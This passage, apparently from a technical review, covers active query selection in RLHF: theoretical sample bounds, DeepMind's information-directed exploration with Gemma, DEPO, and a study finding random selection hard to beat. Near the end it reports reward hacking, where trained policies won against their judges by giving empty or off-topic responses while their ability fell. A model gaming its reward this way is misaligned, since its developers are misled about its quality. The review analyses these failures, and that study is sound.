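leaving out constants and logarithms. Four times as many queries therefore halve the bound. The number κ is the largest possible value of 1 / (P(1 − P)). It is 4 if every pair is evenly matched, 150 if rewards can differ by 5, and about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. When almost everyone would prefer the first response, an answer reveals little about how much better it is.

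Das and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on order d/√T in general. In their hard case, a response consists of d either/or choices, and the person has a slight preference on each. Any method that asks for T comparisons loses at least 0.3 × d/√T on average for some set of preferences. With d = 10 and 1,000 comparisons, that is about 0.1. This case is pessimistic because each preference has a weight of either 1/√T or −1/√T, so the preferences become weaker as T grows. Learning strong preferences may take far fewer comparisons.

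A variant of APO does not assume that preferences come from a reward. The gap still shrinks at a rate of 1/√T if every prompt has one response that people prefer to each of the others at least half the time.

### How random prompts can miss an exception

Choosing prompts at random has no such guarantee for the worst prompt, as Das and colleagues prove with their example of a single exceptional prompt. With 1,000 prompts, the numbers are:

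| | Feature difference (better − worse) | True advantage, weights (6.9, 12.0) | Learned advantage, weights (13.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 999 ordinary prompts | (1, 0) | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 exception | (−0.5, 0.87) | 6.9 | −6.9 |

Fifty random queries miss the exception 95% of the time. The person almost always prefers the better response, so the weight on the first feature probably grows to the size limit, and the policy gets the exception wrong. This happens with at least 90% probability, and the gap is 6.9.

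APO would find the exception by its second query. All prompts start out equally uncertain, but after one query about an ordinary prompt, only the exception still involves an unexplored direction. Two correct answers are enough to rank the responses correctly for every prompt. The general guarantee doesn't establish this, because κ is about a million here. After 50 queries, d × √(κ/T) is about 280, while even the worst possible policy has a gap of only 6.9.

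The counterexample is atypical. It requires an exception so rare that random selection misses it, and a feature that no other prompt tests. If 5% of the prompts were exceptions, 100 random queries would miss all of them only 0.6% of the time. The result also depends on measuring the gap at the worst prompt. Averaged over all 1,000 prompts, the gap is 0.007.

Random selection also has guarantees when the loss is averaged over prompts. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) studies a related problem in which the learner receives noisy scores instead of comparisons. Its bound for active learning is never worse than its bound for passive learning, but both are at most of order d²/ε² for an average gap of ε. Active selection may still need far fewer samples on a particular problem. The loss on the worst prompt is the right measure when a rare mistake would be serious,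 such as a bad answer to someone describing a medical emergency.

### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

A chatbot can't choose its users' prompts, but its developers can choose when to ask for a comparison. Ji, He and Gu (2024) study this situation in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*. Their bounds depend on d, which is again the number of features, and Δ, the smallest difference in reward, over all prompts, between the best response and any response that isn't the best. If the best response to some prompt has a reward of 2.0 and the runner-up has 1.9, Δ is at most 0.1.

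Their algorithm, APPO, does the following for each prompt:

1. It fits the weights to the answers so far.
2. It draws a baseline response at random, estimates how much better each other response is, and adds a bonus for uncertainty.
3. It takes the response with the highest total. If the uncertainty about this response and the baseline is below a threshold, it uses the response and asks nothing.
4. Otherwise, it draws a response from the current policy, asks the person to compare it with the baseline, and makes responses with high estimates more likely.

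Ji and colleagues set the threshold so that, whenever APPO doesn't ask, it can overestimate its chosen response by less than Δ. Every response except the best falls short by at least Δ, so the chosen response must be the best one. Only rounds with a query can add to the regret, and the number of queries has a limit that doesn't depend on how many prompts arrive. The regret is of order d²/Δ and the number of queries is of order d²/Δ²:

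| d | Δ | Regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 500 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 4,000 | 40,000 |

These figures leave out enormous constant and logarithmic factors. With the constants from the proof, the guarantee for the first row allows more than a trillion queries. The formula shows how the requirement changes with d and Δ, but it is not useful for setting a query budget.

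APPO also needs the value of Δ in advance. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values, which would use more queries. A bigger problem is that Δ may be tiny, because a language model can write many responses of almost equal quality. If Δ is 0.001, d²/Δ² rises to 100 million, and most of those queries would go towards avoiding a loss that nobody would notice.

The algorithm in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) does not rely on Δ, but its regret keeps growing. It draws pairs of plausible reward functions at random and requests a human comparison only if the two functions differ enough, on average, in how they compare the two clips. Raising this threshold saves queries but increases regret. Over T rounds, regret grows as T^(1−b) and the number of queries as T^(2b), where the designer chooses b between 0 and 1/2. For 10,000 rounds, these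 rates give a regret of 1,000 with 100 queries at b = 1/4, and a regret of 100 with 10,000 queries at b = 1/2.

An earlier lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off in general. APPO avoids this limit only by assuming a fixed, known Δ. Wu and Sun's figures also include only the dependence on T. With ten features, one term of their regret bound exceeds 300 million for any T.

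### Exploring first and asking later

In robot tasks, the learner also has to reach a situation before anyone can judge what it does there. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) separates collecting behaviour from judging it. The algorithm first learns how the robot's world responds to its actions. It then finds pairs of policies whose behaviour differs in directions that earlier pairs haven't covered, and records a clip from each policy. People judge the pairs all at once, after the clips have been recorded. The number of answers needed for a gap of ε is of order κ²d²/ε². This number doesn't grow with the number of states the robot can be in, though the amount of practice may.

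The clips in the Pong experiment, where asking every question at the start worked badly, showed only an untrained player. Zhan and colleagues assume that exploration can cover every kind of behaviour that matters, so the two results may not conflict. Computing the best pairs of policies is impractical, even in small problems.

The κ² factor is another weakness. If the total rewards of two clips can differ by 5, κ² is more than 22,000, and it grows exponentially with that difference. Zhan and colleagues reduce it by having people compare single actions instead of whole clips, since one action usually changes the total reward much less. But people then have to judge how well things would go after each action, which may be harder.

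In *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) try to explain why people needed to judge less than 1% of the robot's experience in 2017. Their algorithm uses human answers only to estimate the reward. It then keeps that estimate fixed while it repeatedly improves the policy and measures its performance, which takes a lot of simulated practice but no human time. So the number of queries can be a small fraction of the total experience. The proof requires a baseline policy that provides an informative comparison for any behaviour the robot might try, and the designer has to find one.

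Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose queries in batches using *optimal experimental design*, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing the measurements that reveal the most about unknown quantities. They aim to maximise the determinant of a matrix V, which is like APO's H without the P(1 − P) factor. A larger determinant means a smaller range of plausible weights.

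For example, suppose V starts at 1 for each of two features. If the options in each of 100 comparisons differ by 1 on the first feature alone, the determinant is 101 × 1 = 101. If the comparisons are split equally between the features, it is 51 × 51 = 2,601. The area of plausible weights is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant, so splitting the comparisons makes the area about one-fifth as large.

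Schlaginhaufen and colleagues' algorithm draws a plausible reward function at random, trains a policy for it, and collects clips without asking anything until the determinant has grown by a set factor. It then picks the most informative pairs one by one, and stops once they provide as much information as asking about every pair once would. Several people can answer a batch at the same time, and the number of batches grows only with the logarithm of T. The method saves no queries in the worst case, but it saved many when they trained a simulated cart to balance a pole.

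The guarantees compare as follows, without constants and logarithms. All of these results assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, although some of the papers also have extensions:

| Work | Main further assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Das and colleagues | The learner can choose any prompt and pair of responses | Gap of d√(κ/T) at the worst prompt |
| Ji and colleagues | Δ is above zero and known | Regret of d²/Δ with d²/Δ² queries |
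| Wu and Sun | The same features also determine how the world responds | Regret of T^(1−b) with T^(2b) queries |
| Zhan and colleagues | Exploration gives an accurate model of the world | Gap of ε with κ²d²/ε² queries |
| Du and colleagues | A suitable baseline policy exists | Gap of ε with few queries relative to practice |
| Schlaginhaufen and colleagues | A training method finds a near-best policy for any given reward | Regret of √(κd³T) |

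### Optimism that wastes queries

Many exploration methods use *optimism*, which means treating an uncertain option as if it were as good as the evidence allows. The learner tries the option and finds out whether it is good. This works well with numerical rewards, because trying an option reveals its reward. But a comparison reveals only the difference between two options, which may not be the difference the learner needs to know.

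*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that an optimistic algorithm called VPO can fail because it keeps asking for uninformative comparisons. In the simplest version of the paper's example, there are three responses: A, with a reward of 1, and B and C, with rewards of 0. VPO measures every reward relative to A. Until someone compares B or C with A, either might be much better than A, so the policy strongly favours both. VPO draws both responses in each query from that policy, so people keep comparing B with C, which doesn't show whether either is better than A.

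The first query compares two random responses and leaves A out with probability 4/9. If A is left out, the chance of drawing it afterwards is at most about exp(−R/β), where R is the largest reward the algorithm considers possible and β is the strength of the KL penalty. Li and Yan show that, with probability at least 16%, the gap stays at 1/2 or more for exp(R/β)/2 rounds. That is 11,000 rounds when R/β is 10 and more than 240 million when it is 20.

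Comparing each new response with one from the fixed starting policy also fails if that policy is poor. People nearly always prefer the new response, so their answers don't help to choose between two good ones. Li and Yan instead compare responses from the current policy with ones from the previous policy, and measure uncertainty relative to the current one. Their regret bound no longer grows exponentially with R/β, and for β = 0.1 it grows roughly as T^0.52. The proof covers only a single prompt with a limited list of responses.

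### Coverage improves as the policy does

VPO's failure is an extreme case of poor *coverage*. A policy used to generate comparisons has good coverage if it often produces the responses that the best policy would produce. If no comparison includes those responses, people can't show that they prefer them.

Suppose the best response to a prompt has a 1% chance under the starting policy, and every query compares two responses drawn from the policy. About 10 of the first 500 queries will compare the best response with a different one. If training on those answers raises the best response's chance to 20%, about 160 of the next 500 queries will make such a comparison, and at 50%, about 250 will. Drawing responses from the current policy, or *on-policy sampling*, can therefore speed up learning as the policy improves. If the developers had collected all the comparisons from the starting policy beforehand,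 only about 10 in every 500 would be useful.

On-policy sampling can't help if the best response almost never appears. If its starting chance is 0.01%, it probably won't appear in any of 500 queries. Useful queries also become rarer again near the end. When the best response has a 95% chance, only about 48 queries in 500 compare it with anything else. Wu and Sun pair the newest policy with the one before it partly to avoid comparing two nearly identical clips.

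### Deep networks and real people

Most of these proofs treat the features as fixed, so the learner only has to find their weights. Developers usually retrain the whole network, which changes the features too. Du and colleagues prove results for a neural network, but only one with two layers that meets further technical conditions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, points out that researchers haven't fully studied how well the approximations behind active selection work for deep reward models.

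Even with fixed features, the bounds are far too large to be practical. A language model with 7 billion parameters may have d = 4,096 features in its last layer. For Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is 1.7 billion, yet in *ResponseRank* about 580 comparisons were nearly enough for familiar material. A likely explanation is that people's preferences depend mainly on a few combinations of features, which a worst-case bound can't take into account. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a bound that adapts to the particular problem, but it applies to the reward model and doesn't establish how that model's accuracy affects the language model trained on it.

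The assumptions about people matter just as much. Most of these proofs assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so they almost never make a mistake on an obvious pair. Suppose a person gives one answer in ten at random. The true weights on two features are 10 and 3, and the options in each query differ by one point on one feature. The person picks the better option 95% of the time on the first feature and 91% on the second. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these rates into weights of about 2.9 and 2.3. The policy would then give up 1 point of the first feature for 1.5 points of the second, which lowers the true reward by 5.5. With more answers, the fit would only settle more closely on these wrong weights. Assuming that some answers are random, as Christiano and colleagues do, would correct the weights, but only if the assumed rate were about right.

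The value of a query also depends on who answers it. Some algorithms choose the annotator as well as the question, but according to the review, many of them assume a person is equally reliable on every topic. A nurse may be an excellent judge of medical answers but a poor judge of computer code.

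## Matching 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000 in a language model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind measured how many labels a careful choice of queries saves when a whole language model is learning, which proofs like these don't show. Their algorithm collects labels while the policy trains, selecting the responses whose ranking is most uncertain. After fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy did as well as one trained in the usual way on 200,000. They project that the saving would reach a factor of 1,000 after a million labels.

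### The experiment

The policy was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models. It had been trained on ordinary text and examples of good answers, but not yet on comparisons. The prompts came from an internal Google collection and covered writing, coding, summarising, mathematics and science. The researchers used 200,000 of them for training, 1,000 for tuning the algorithms and another 1,000 for the final test. Each training prompt produced one preference query, and the queries were sent in batches of 64, so 20,000 labels took about 313 batches.

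A simulated annotator answered every query. It was a reward model that Google had built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a language model much larger than the policy, and trained on people's choices. It scored both responses and chose one at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so unlike the scripted teachers in most of the robot experiments, it sometimes chose the response it had scored lower. The researchers wanted an annotator whose preferences were too complex for the policy to represent easily, since people's preferences may be too.

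The trained policy and the original policy each wrote a response to the same 1,000 test prompts. The win rate was the average probability that the simulated annotator would prefer the trained policy's response. A policy that had learned nothing would score 50%.

### Four ways to collect the labels

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms with about the same number of parameters and similar update rules:

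| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | When training happens | Pair in each query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original one | Once, after all the labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | The latest one, replaced every 400 batches | From scratch every 400 batches, on all labels so far | Random |
| Online | The current one | After every batch | Random two of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current one | After every batch | The two of 16 with the most uncertain ranking |

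Periodic training lets people judge better responses as the policy improves. But it retrains only every 400 batches, so it is the same as offline training for the first 25,600 labels. Shorter periods work better but require training the reward model and policy from scratch more often. The online algorithm avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models a little after each batch.

The online algorithm also gets more training out of each prompt. It trains the policy on the pair that the annotator compared and on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. It then trains on the best and worst responses to another 64 prompts, which it picks using only the reward model's scores. The offline algorithm trains its policy on random pairs. Some of the gain from going online may therefore come from the online algorithm's extra pairs rather than the timing of the labels.

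The researchers also tried updating the policy online but, like DPO, without a reward model. This worked somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their online algorithm. One likely reason is that a reward model can score the 14 responses that nobody compared.

### The affirmative nudge

To update the policy, the algorithm takes a pair of responses, Y and Y′, and calculates

signal for Y = P(Y preferred to Y′) − 1/2 + ε

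where P is the reward model's prediction. A positive signal makes Y more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The algorithm then swaps the two responses and does the same for Y′. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a running average of its own recent parameters. This average moves along with the policy, so the penalty slows change without tying the policy to its starting point.

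Asghari and colleagues call the small positive number ε an *affirmative nudge*. Suppose the reward model gives Y an 80% chance of being preferred. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.30 for Y and −0.30 for Y′. Adding ε = 0.05 to each makes them +0.35 and −0.25. If the two responses are evenly matched, both signals are +0.05 instead of zero.

This tiny change matters because earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers could return to a policy saved before the collapse, or delay the collapse with a lower learning rate, but both remedies gave worse results than the nudge. With the nudge, training remained stable at the normal learning rate.

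*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar effect when a policy trains on responses from another source, such as an older copy of itself. When the responses are sampled from the current policy, adding a constant to every signal makes no difference on average. The probabilities of all responses must add up to one, so the pushes to make each of them more likely cancel out, which doesn't happen when the responses come from another source. With such responses, lowering the probability of a bad one only moves that probability to others, which may be no better.

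A language model with 8 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems, using responses from a copy of the policy that was replaced every 250 steps. All seven runs without a constant collapsed, while a constant of 0.1 kept training stable. Too large a constant slows learning because it makes the policy imitate good and bad responses more equally.

The policy in the DeepMind experiment trained on fresh responses, but many were the best or worst of 16, which aren't typical of what the policy writes. So the same explanation probably applies, although Asghari and colleagues didn't test it.

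Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) explain the constant mathematically in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*. When training includes a KL penalty, adding a constant is the same as training the policy partly to imitate the sampled responses. Under further conditions, the resulting policy does well even if the true reward is the least favourable one that fits the data. This caution reduces the data their guarantee requires. The data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match, whereas without the constant they must cover every policy the training might produce. In their proof, the best constant shrinks as 1/√n with n prompts, so a hundred times as many prompts make it one-tenth the size. The proof concerns a fixed data set with known rewards, so it doesn't directly cover online learning from comparisons.

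### A hundred small networks

The information-directed algorithm adds a measure of uncertainty to the reward model. Training 100 separate reward models of this size would take 900 billion parameters. Asghari and colleagues instead use one large network to turn each response into a list of numbers, and pass that list to 100 pairs of small networks. Each pair consists of

- a *prior network*, which has random weights that never change, and
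- a *differential network*, which learns from the labels.

The reward from each pair is the sum of its two outputs. Training adjusts the differential network until this sum predicts the labels. For responses like those the annotator has already compared, the adjustments largely cancel the random differences between the prior networks, so all 100 pairs give similar predictions. For unfamiliar responses, these differences remain and the predictions vary more.

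This design is a type of *epistemic neural network*, a network whose output depends on an extra input, here the number of the pair to use. "Epistemic" refers to uncertainty from a lack of data, which more labels could remove.

For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. The algorithm asks about the pair whose predictions vary most across the networks. Christiano and colleagues used the same rule in 2017 with three networks. Another small network estimates the reward used to train the policy, so the 100 pairs of networks affect only which questions the algorithm asks.

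In one example from the paper, the prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from lettuce, celery and melons is positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a preference between them would show little. The highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice depends on which answer is right.

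This example was produced before the reward model had seen any labels. At that stage, the small networks are still random, so the variance mainly reflects how differently the large network represents the two responses. The rule favours varied pairs at first and accounts for the annotator's earlier answers only as labels arrive.

### Why the same rule had failed before

Several of the same researchers had tested this rule two years earlier in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which trained only the reward model and left the language model unchanged. For each prompt, the language model wrote 100 responses, and the reward model chose the best. Picking the pair with the highest variance worked very well early on but later fell far behind *double Thompson sampling*. That method draws one network at random from the ensemble and takes the response it scores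 highest, then repeats this with other random draws until it gets a different response. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best.

Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the variance rule wasted queries on responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling avoided this and matched the result of 30,000 random queries with about one-tenth as many.

Asghari and colleagues return to the variance rule in their 2026 paper but don't explain why it now works. It may work because the policy now improves during training. In 2024, the 100 candidates always came from a fixed model, so they continued to include many poor responses. In 2026, they come from the current policy, which writes fewer poor responses as it learns. The online algorithm may therefore reduce the number of poor responses that double Thompson sampling previously helped avoid. Asghari and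 colleagues don't report testing double Thompson sampling in the new setting, so it could still be better than the variance rule.

### The measured gain

All three alternatives did much better than offline training, and information-directed exploration did best. Offline training needed more than 200,000 labels to match the win rate that information-directed exploration reached with 20,000, a more than tenfold gain in label efficiency. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on choosing queries for language models reported gains of two to five times on a narrower range of prompts.

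The tenfold figure reflects the combined effect of fresh responses, extra training pairs, the nudge and the choice of queries. The fairest measure of the effect of query choice is the difference between the online and information-directed algorithms. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review, notes that plain online and periodic training helped but didn't close the gap. So better queries do seem to save labels here, even though other researchers have found that active selection for DPO often does no better than random choice.

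The paper also shows the policies' answers to a multiple-choice problem about walking speed. The offline policy makes an algebra mistake and concludes that none of the options is correct, while the information-directed policy reasons more briefly and gets the right answer. The researchers chose simple and extreme examples, so this one doesn't show how often the information-directed policy reasons better.

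### From ten times to a thousand

The gain of 1,000 is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to the win rates of both algorithms:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate after n labels. It is 50% at n = a and approaches 100% as n grows. The exponent b sets how fast the share of comparisons that the policy loses shrinks. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many labels halve that share.

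Let a₁ and b₁ be the values for information-directed exploration, and a₂ and b₂ those for offline training. The number of offline labels, m, that gives the same win rate as n information-directed labels is

m = a₂ × (n / a₁)^(b₁ / b₂)

The gain, m / n, therefore grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). If the exponents were equal, the gain would stay at 10 however many labels people provided. For it to rise from 10 to 1,000 while the labels increase 50-fold, from 20,000 to 1,000,000, b₁ has to be about 2.2 times b₂. Small changes in that ratio have large effects:

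| b₁ / b₂ | Projected gain at 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 1.8 | 230 |
| 2.2 | 1,100 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

The ratio is hard to measure accurately because the offline curve is so flat. Suppose b₂ is 0.1 and the offline policy loses 20% of comparisons. Cutting its losses to 19% would take about 67% more labels, so an error of one percentage point in a measured win rate would greatly change the projected gain.

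The projection also extends far beyond the data. There are five times as many labels as training prompts at a million labels, and 5,000 times as many at the billion that offline training is projected to need. The formula assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which seems unlikely for this set of prompts. If a prompt has a correct one-word answer and the original policy already gives it, the trained policy can only tie. If 10% of prompts were like this, the win rate couldn't exceed 95%. In the 2024 experiments, all the curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models.

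There is still good reason to expect the gain to grow, because as a policy improves, the responses it needs to learn about become rarer in offline labels. The square-root law covers only comparisons that don't depend on earlier answers, so it doesn't rule out faster progress. Growth is plausible, but the figure of 1,000 is little more than a guess.

### A simulator instead of people

The same simulated annotator provided the training labels and decided the win rates in this experiment, and no person judged the policies. A policy that learned to exploit the annotator's quirks would therefore score well, and choosing queries efficiently would also help it learn those quirks faster. The simulator is itself a reward model trained on human choices, and Gao and colleagues showed how far such a model can diverge from the preferences it represents once a policy is optimised against it.

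Like people, the simulator sometimes answers the same query differently. A similar simulator from 2024 agreed with about 75% of real human choices on new pairs, and gave the same answer to a repeated query only 62% of the time on average. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare this to asking a different person each time. But the simulator's mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, unlike those of real annotators. People might make more mistakes on the queries this algorithm selects, or they might make fewer, because responses with different meanings are easier to tell apart.

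Other researchers can't easily check the result, because Asghari and colleagues say they don't intend to give enough detail to reproduce it and the prompts are internal to Google. They developed all four algorithms by trial and error, so the gain also depends on how well they tuned the offline algorithm.

The online method also needs annotators throughout training, because they would have to finish each batch of 64 before the next update. If each batch took five minutes, 20,000 labels would take about 26 hours, which a company could manage by having many annotators work in parallel.

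The experiment covers only single responses. In a conversation, a good reply may be a question that leads to a better answer later, but comparing two replies on their own may not reveal this. The researchers suggest adding a model that predicts future reward. They also leave the choice of prompts for later work, so the algorithm uses one query on every prompt, even when there is little to learn from it.

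### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DEPO, an online version of DPO with no separate reward model. DEPO uses uncertainty to change the policy's training rather than to select which pairs to ask about. The training keeps the policy producing responses about which past comparisons provide little information.

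DEPO first represents each response by 512 numbers taken from inside the language model. For a pair of responses, z is the difference between their two lists. A matrix V records the directions that past comparisons have covered, much like H in Das and colleagues' algorithm, and the bonus for a pair is

bonus = c × √(zᵀV⁻¹z)

where c keeps typical bonuses at a similar size throughout training. For each past query, DEPO then adds to the usual DPO objective a term proportional to

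σ(s(y′) + bonus)

Here y′ is one of the two responses in the query. As in DPO, s(y′) is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability of y′ to the reference model's.

This term protects responses that training may have made unlikely too early. Suppose training has made a response less likely, so that s is −2. The push to make it more likely again is proportional to the slope of σ, which is 0.10 without a bonus and 0.25 with a bonus of 2. An uncertain response so gets more than twice the push. If training hasn't changed the response's probability, the same bonus weakens the push by reducing the slope from 0.25 to 0.10.

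Zhang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in three rounds, using another reward model as the simulated annotator. They compared DEPO with online DPO and with XPO and POPO, two other methods that add exploration bonuses. These are the percentages after the third round:

| Test | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on prompts like those in training | 72.5 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
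| Win rate on general prompts | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, with a different judge | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 41.6 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 77.4 | 78.4 | 77.6 | 78.4 |

DEPO leads POPO by only 0.4 to 1.4 points, and the reported margins of error are about half a point or more for each score. The AlpacaEval result is the most encouraging because the judge there didn't provide the training labels. DEPO also did better than DPO at programming, where the program that passed more tests won each comparison. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, while DPO solved 57.6% and 14.5%.

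These results imply a much smaller saving than the DeepMind experiment. On prompts like those in training, DEPO's win rate rose from 68.9% after two rounds to 74.1% after three. If it rose steadily, it passed DPO's final 72.5% about two-thirds of the way through the third round, which would save roughly 10% of the labels. On the general prompts, the same calculation gives about 16%. But DPO was already learning online here, so these savings reflect only the bonus, while the DeepMind experiment's tenfold gain is relative to offline training.

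Another test supports collecting labels on the current policy's responses. The final win rate on general prompts was 92.5% when both responses came from the current policy, and 91.7% when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the original model. The average reward was also much lower in the second setup.

The bonus's weight also needs careful tuning. DEPO's win rate on prompts like those in training fell to 72.4% with twice the recommended weight and to 72.2% with a tenth of it, both slightly below plain DPO's. A team with few labels may be unable to run the tests needed to find a good weight.

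The theory offers less support than it appears to. Zhang and colleagues prove that, when the comparisons cover all d directions well, the part of the regret due to exploration grows as √(dT/γ) over T rounds instead of d√T, where γ measures how well the least-covered direction is covered. But their proof also assumes that z has length at most 1, so γ can't exceed 1/d, and the new bound is never smaller than the old one, apart from logarithmic factors.

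## When choosing the questions does no better than random

The tenfold saving in the DeepMind experiment came from several changes made together. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changed only how the system picks its queries and found that careful selection did no better than picking at random.

### Searching for confident mistakes

Oh and colleagues trained four open-weight language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each model first learned from examples of good answers, then trained with online DPO, in which a judge compared pairs of the current policy's responses. The prompts came from three sets of 10,000 examples, covering harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Random and active selection had equal labelling budgets, probably about 10,000 comparisons per run, since training took 625 steps of 64 pairs and apparently used each pair four times.

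Programs answered every query: DeBERTa, a fairly weak reward model; Skywork, a strong one; Beaver, which specialises in safety; and three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5. The judge that supplied the labels was also used to measure how often the trained policy beat its starting version. Because a policy can learn to exploit its judge, Oh and colleagues also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge and common sense.

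Active selection had two stages:

1. For each prompt, it sampled M responses and estimated the policy's entropy as −(1/M) × Σ log π(y | x). It kept the prompts with the highest entropy, which are those the policy could answer in many different ways.
2. Among the responses to those prompts, it chose the pairs with the largest margin, |s(y) − s(y′)|, where s is the implied reward from the DPO loss.

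The second stage picks the pairs that the policy ranks most confidently. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed this rule to find pairs that the policy ranks confidently but wrongly. The size of a DPO update is proportional to σ(s(rejected) − s(preferred)). When the two scores differ by 3, this factor is 0.95 if the judge disagrees with the policy and 0.05 if the judge agrees. But with that margin, the policy also gives the response it favours a 95% chance of being preferred. If that confidence is accurate, only about one such pair in twenty is a mistake, and the other nineteen barely change the policy. The rule should therefore work best while the policy is often confidently wrong.

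Both measures are also sums over the words of a response, so without a correction for length, the rule tends to favour prompts that get long answers, whether or not those prompts are informative.

Other researchers sometimes test a different rule under the same name. *CoAct* (2026), for example, uses Muldrew and colleagues' method as a baseline but describes it as choosing the pairs with the smallest margins.

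### Win rates, time and stability

Oh and colleagues ran 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, with three runs of each method per combination. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them and active selection in 10. These five show how much the results varied (± gives the standard deviation across runs):

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
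|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.48 ± 0.30 | +0.71 ± 0.17 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.56 ± 0.68 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.09 ± 0.10 | +0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.11 ± 0.57 | −9.42 ± 18.90 |

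Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings little or no benefit. With the GPT-5 judges, active selection looks worse than random selection, which won all six combinations by 3 to 19 percentage points. When the full GPT-5 model was the judge, the actively trained policy won 49% of comparisons, so it was no better than the model it started from.

Active selection was also slow. One cycle of choosing queries and updating the policy took 181 seconds, against 9 seconds for random selection, because the system had to write and score many responses that it never used. This 20-fold difference matters a lot when a program supplies the labels, but much less when people do. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, assume that a person needs five minutes to compare two summaries. At that speed, a batch of 64 comparisons takes more than five hours,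 so saving about 1% of the labels would make up for the three extra minutes of computing. The main problem with this selection rule is that it didn't reduce the number of labels needed.

Active selection's one apparent benefit was stability. With Gemma-2B and the Beaver judge, accuracy fell by an average of 9.55 points under random selection and didn't change under active selection. The large spread across runs suggests that one run caused the difference. Two runs that hardly changed and a third that lost about 28 points would give almost exactly this average and spread.

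Active selection didn't reliably prevent such collapses. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B with the DeBERTa judge, random selection caused no loss. With only three runs each, the difference between six and three is weak evidence that active selection makes collapses less common. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilize training that is prone to collapse, but they don't recommend it as a default.

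### How the win rate rises while ability falls

The win rate can rise while ability falls because the policy exploits its judge's systematic mistakes, another case of overoptimization.

Oh and colleagues followed one collapse of Gemma-2B step by step. Its responses averaged 206 characters at the start, 59 after 200 steps and 4 after 300. By step 500, all 16 responses in the sample were empty, yet the policy was beating its starting version in more than 70% of comparisons. The judge was Beaver, a safety model, which may well score an empty response above a real answer that carries some risk, because an empty response contains nothing harmful.

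A Llama policy trained on DeBERTa's labels failed in a different way. When asked what naphthalene does, it replied with a remark about an election. The policy had found text that the judge scored highly whatever the question. The seven accuracy tests can detect both failures because they don't use the judge. A team that looked only at the win rate would have concluded that training was going well.

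As in the DeepMind experiment, a method may also win more often just because it finds the judge's weaknesses faster. For this reason, the DeBERTa results are the least informative, and the GPT-5 results, where accuracy hardly changed, are probably the most informative.

### Are modern models too good to need it?

Oh and colleagues offer two connected explanations. Modern language models learn so much in pretraining that preference training mainly adjusts their style, which doesn't take carefully chosen examples. And because the current policy generates the responses, even random pairs are varied and relevant to what the policy needs to learn.

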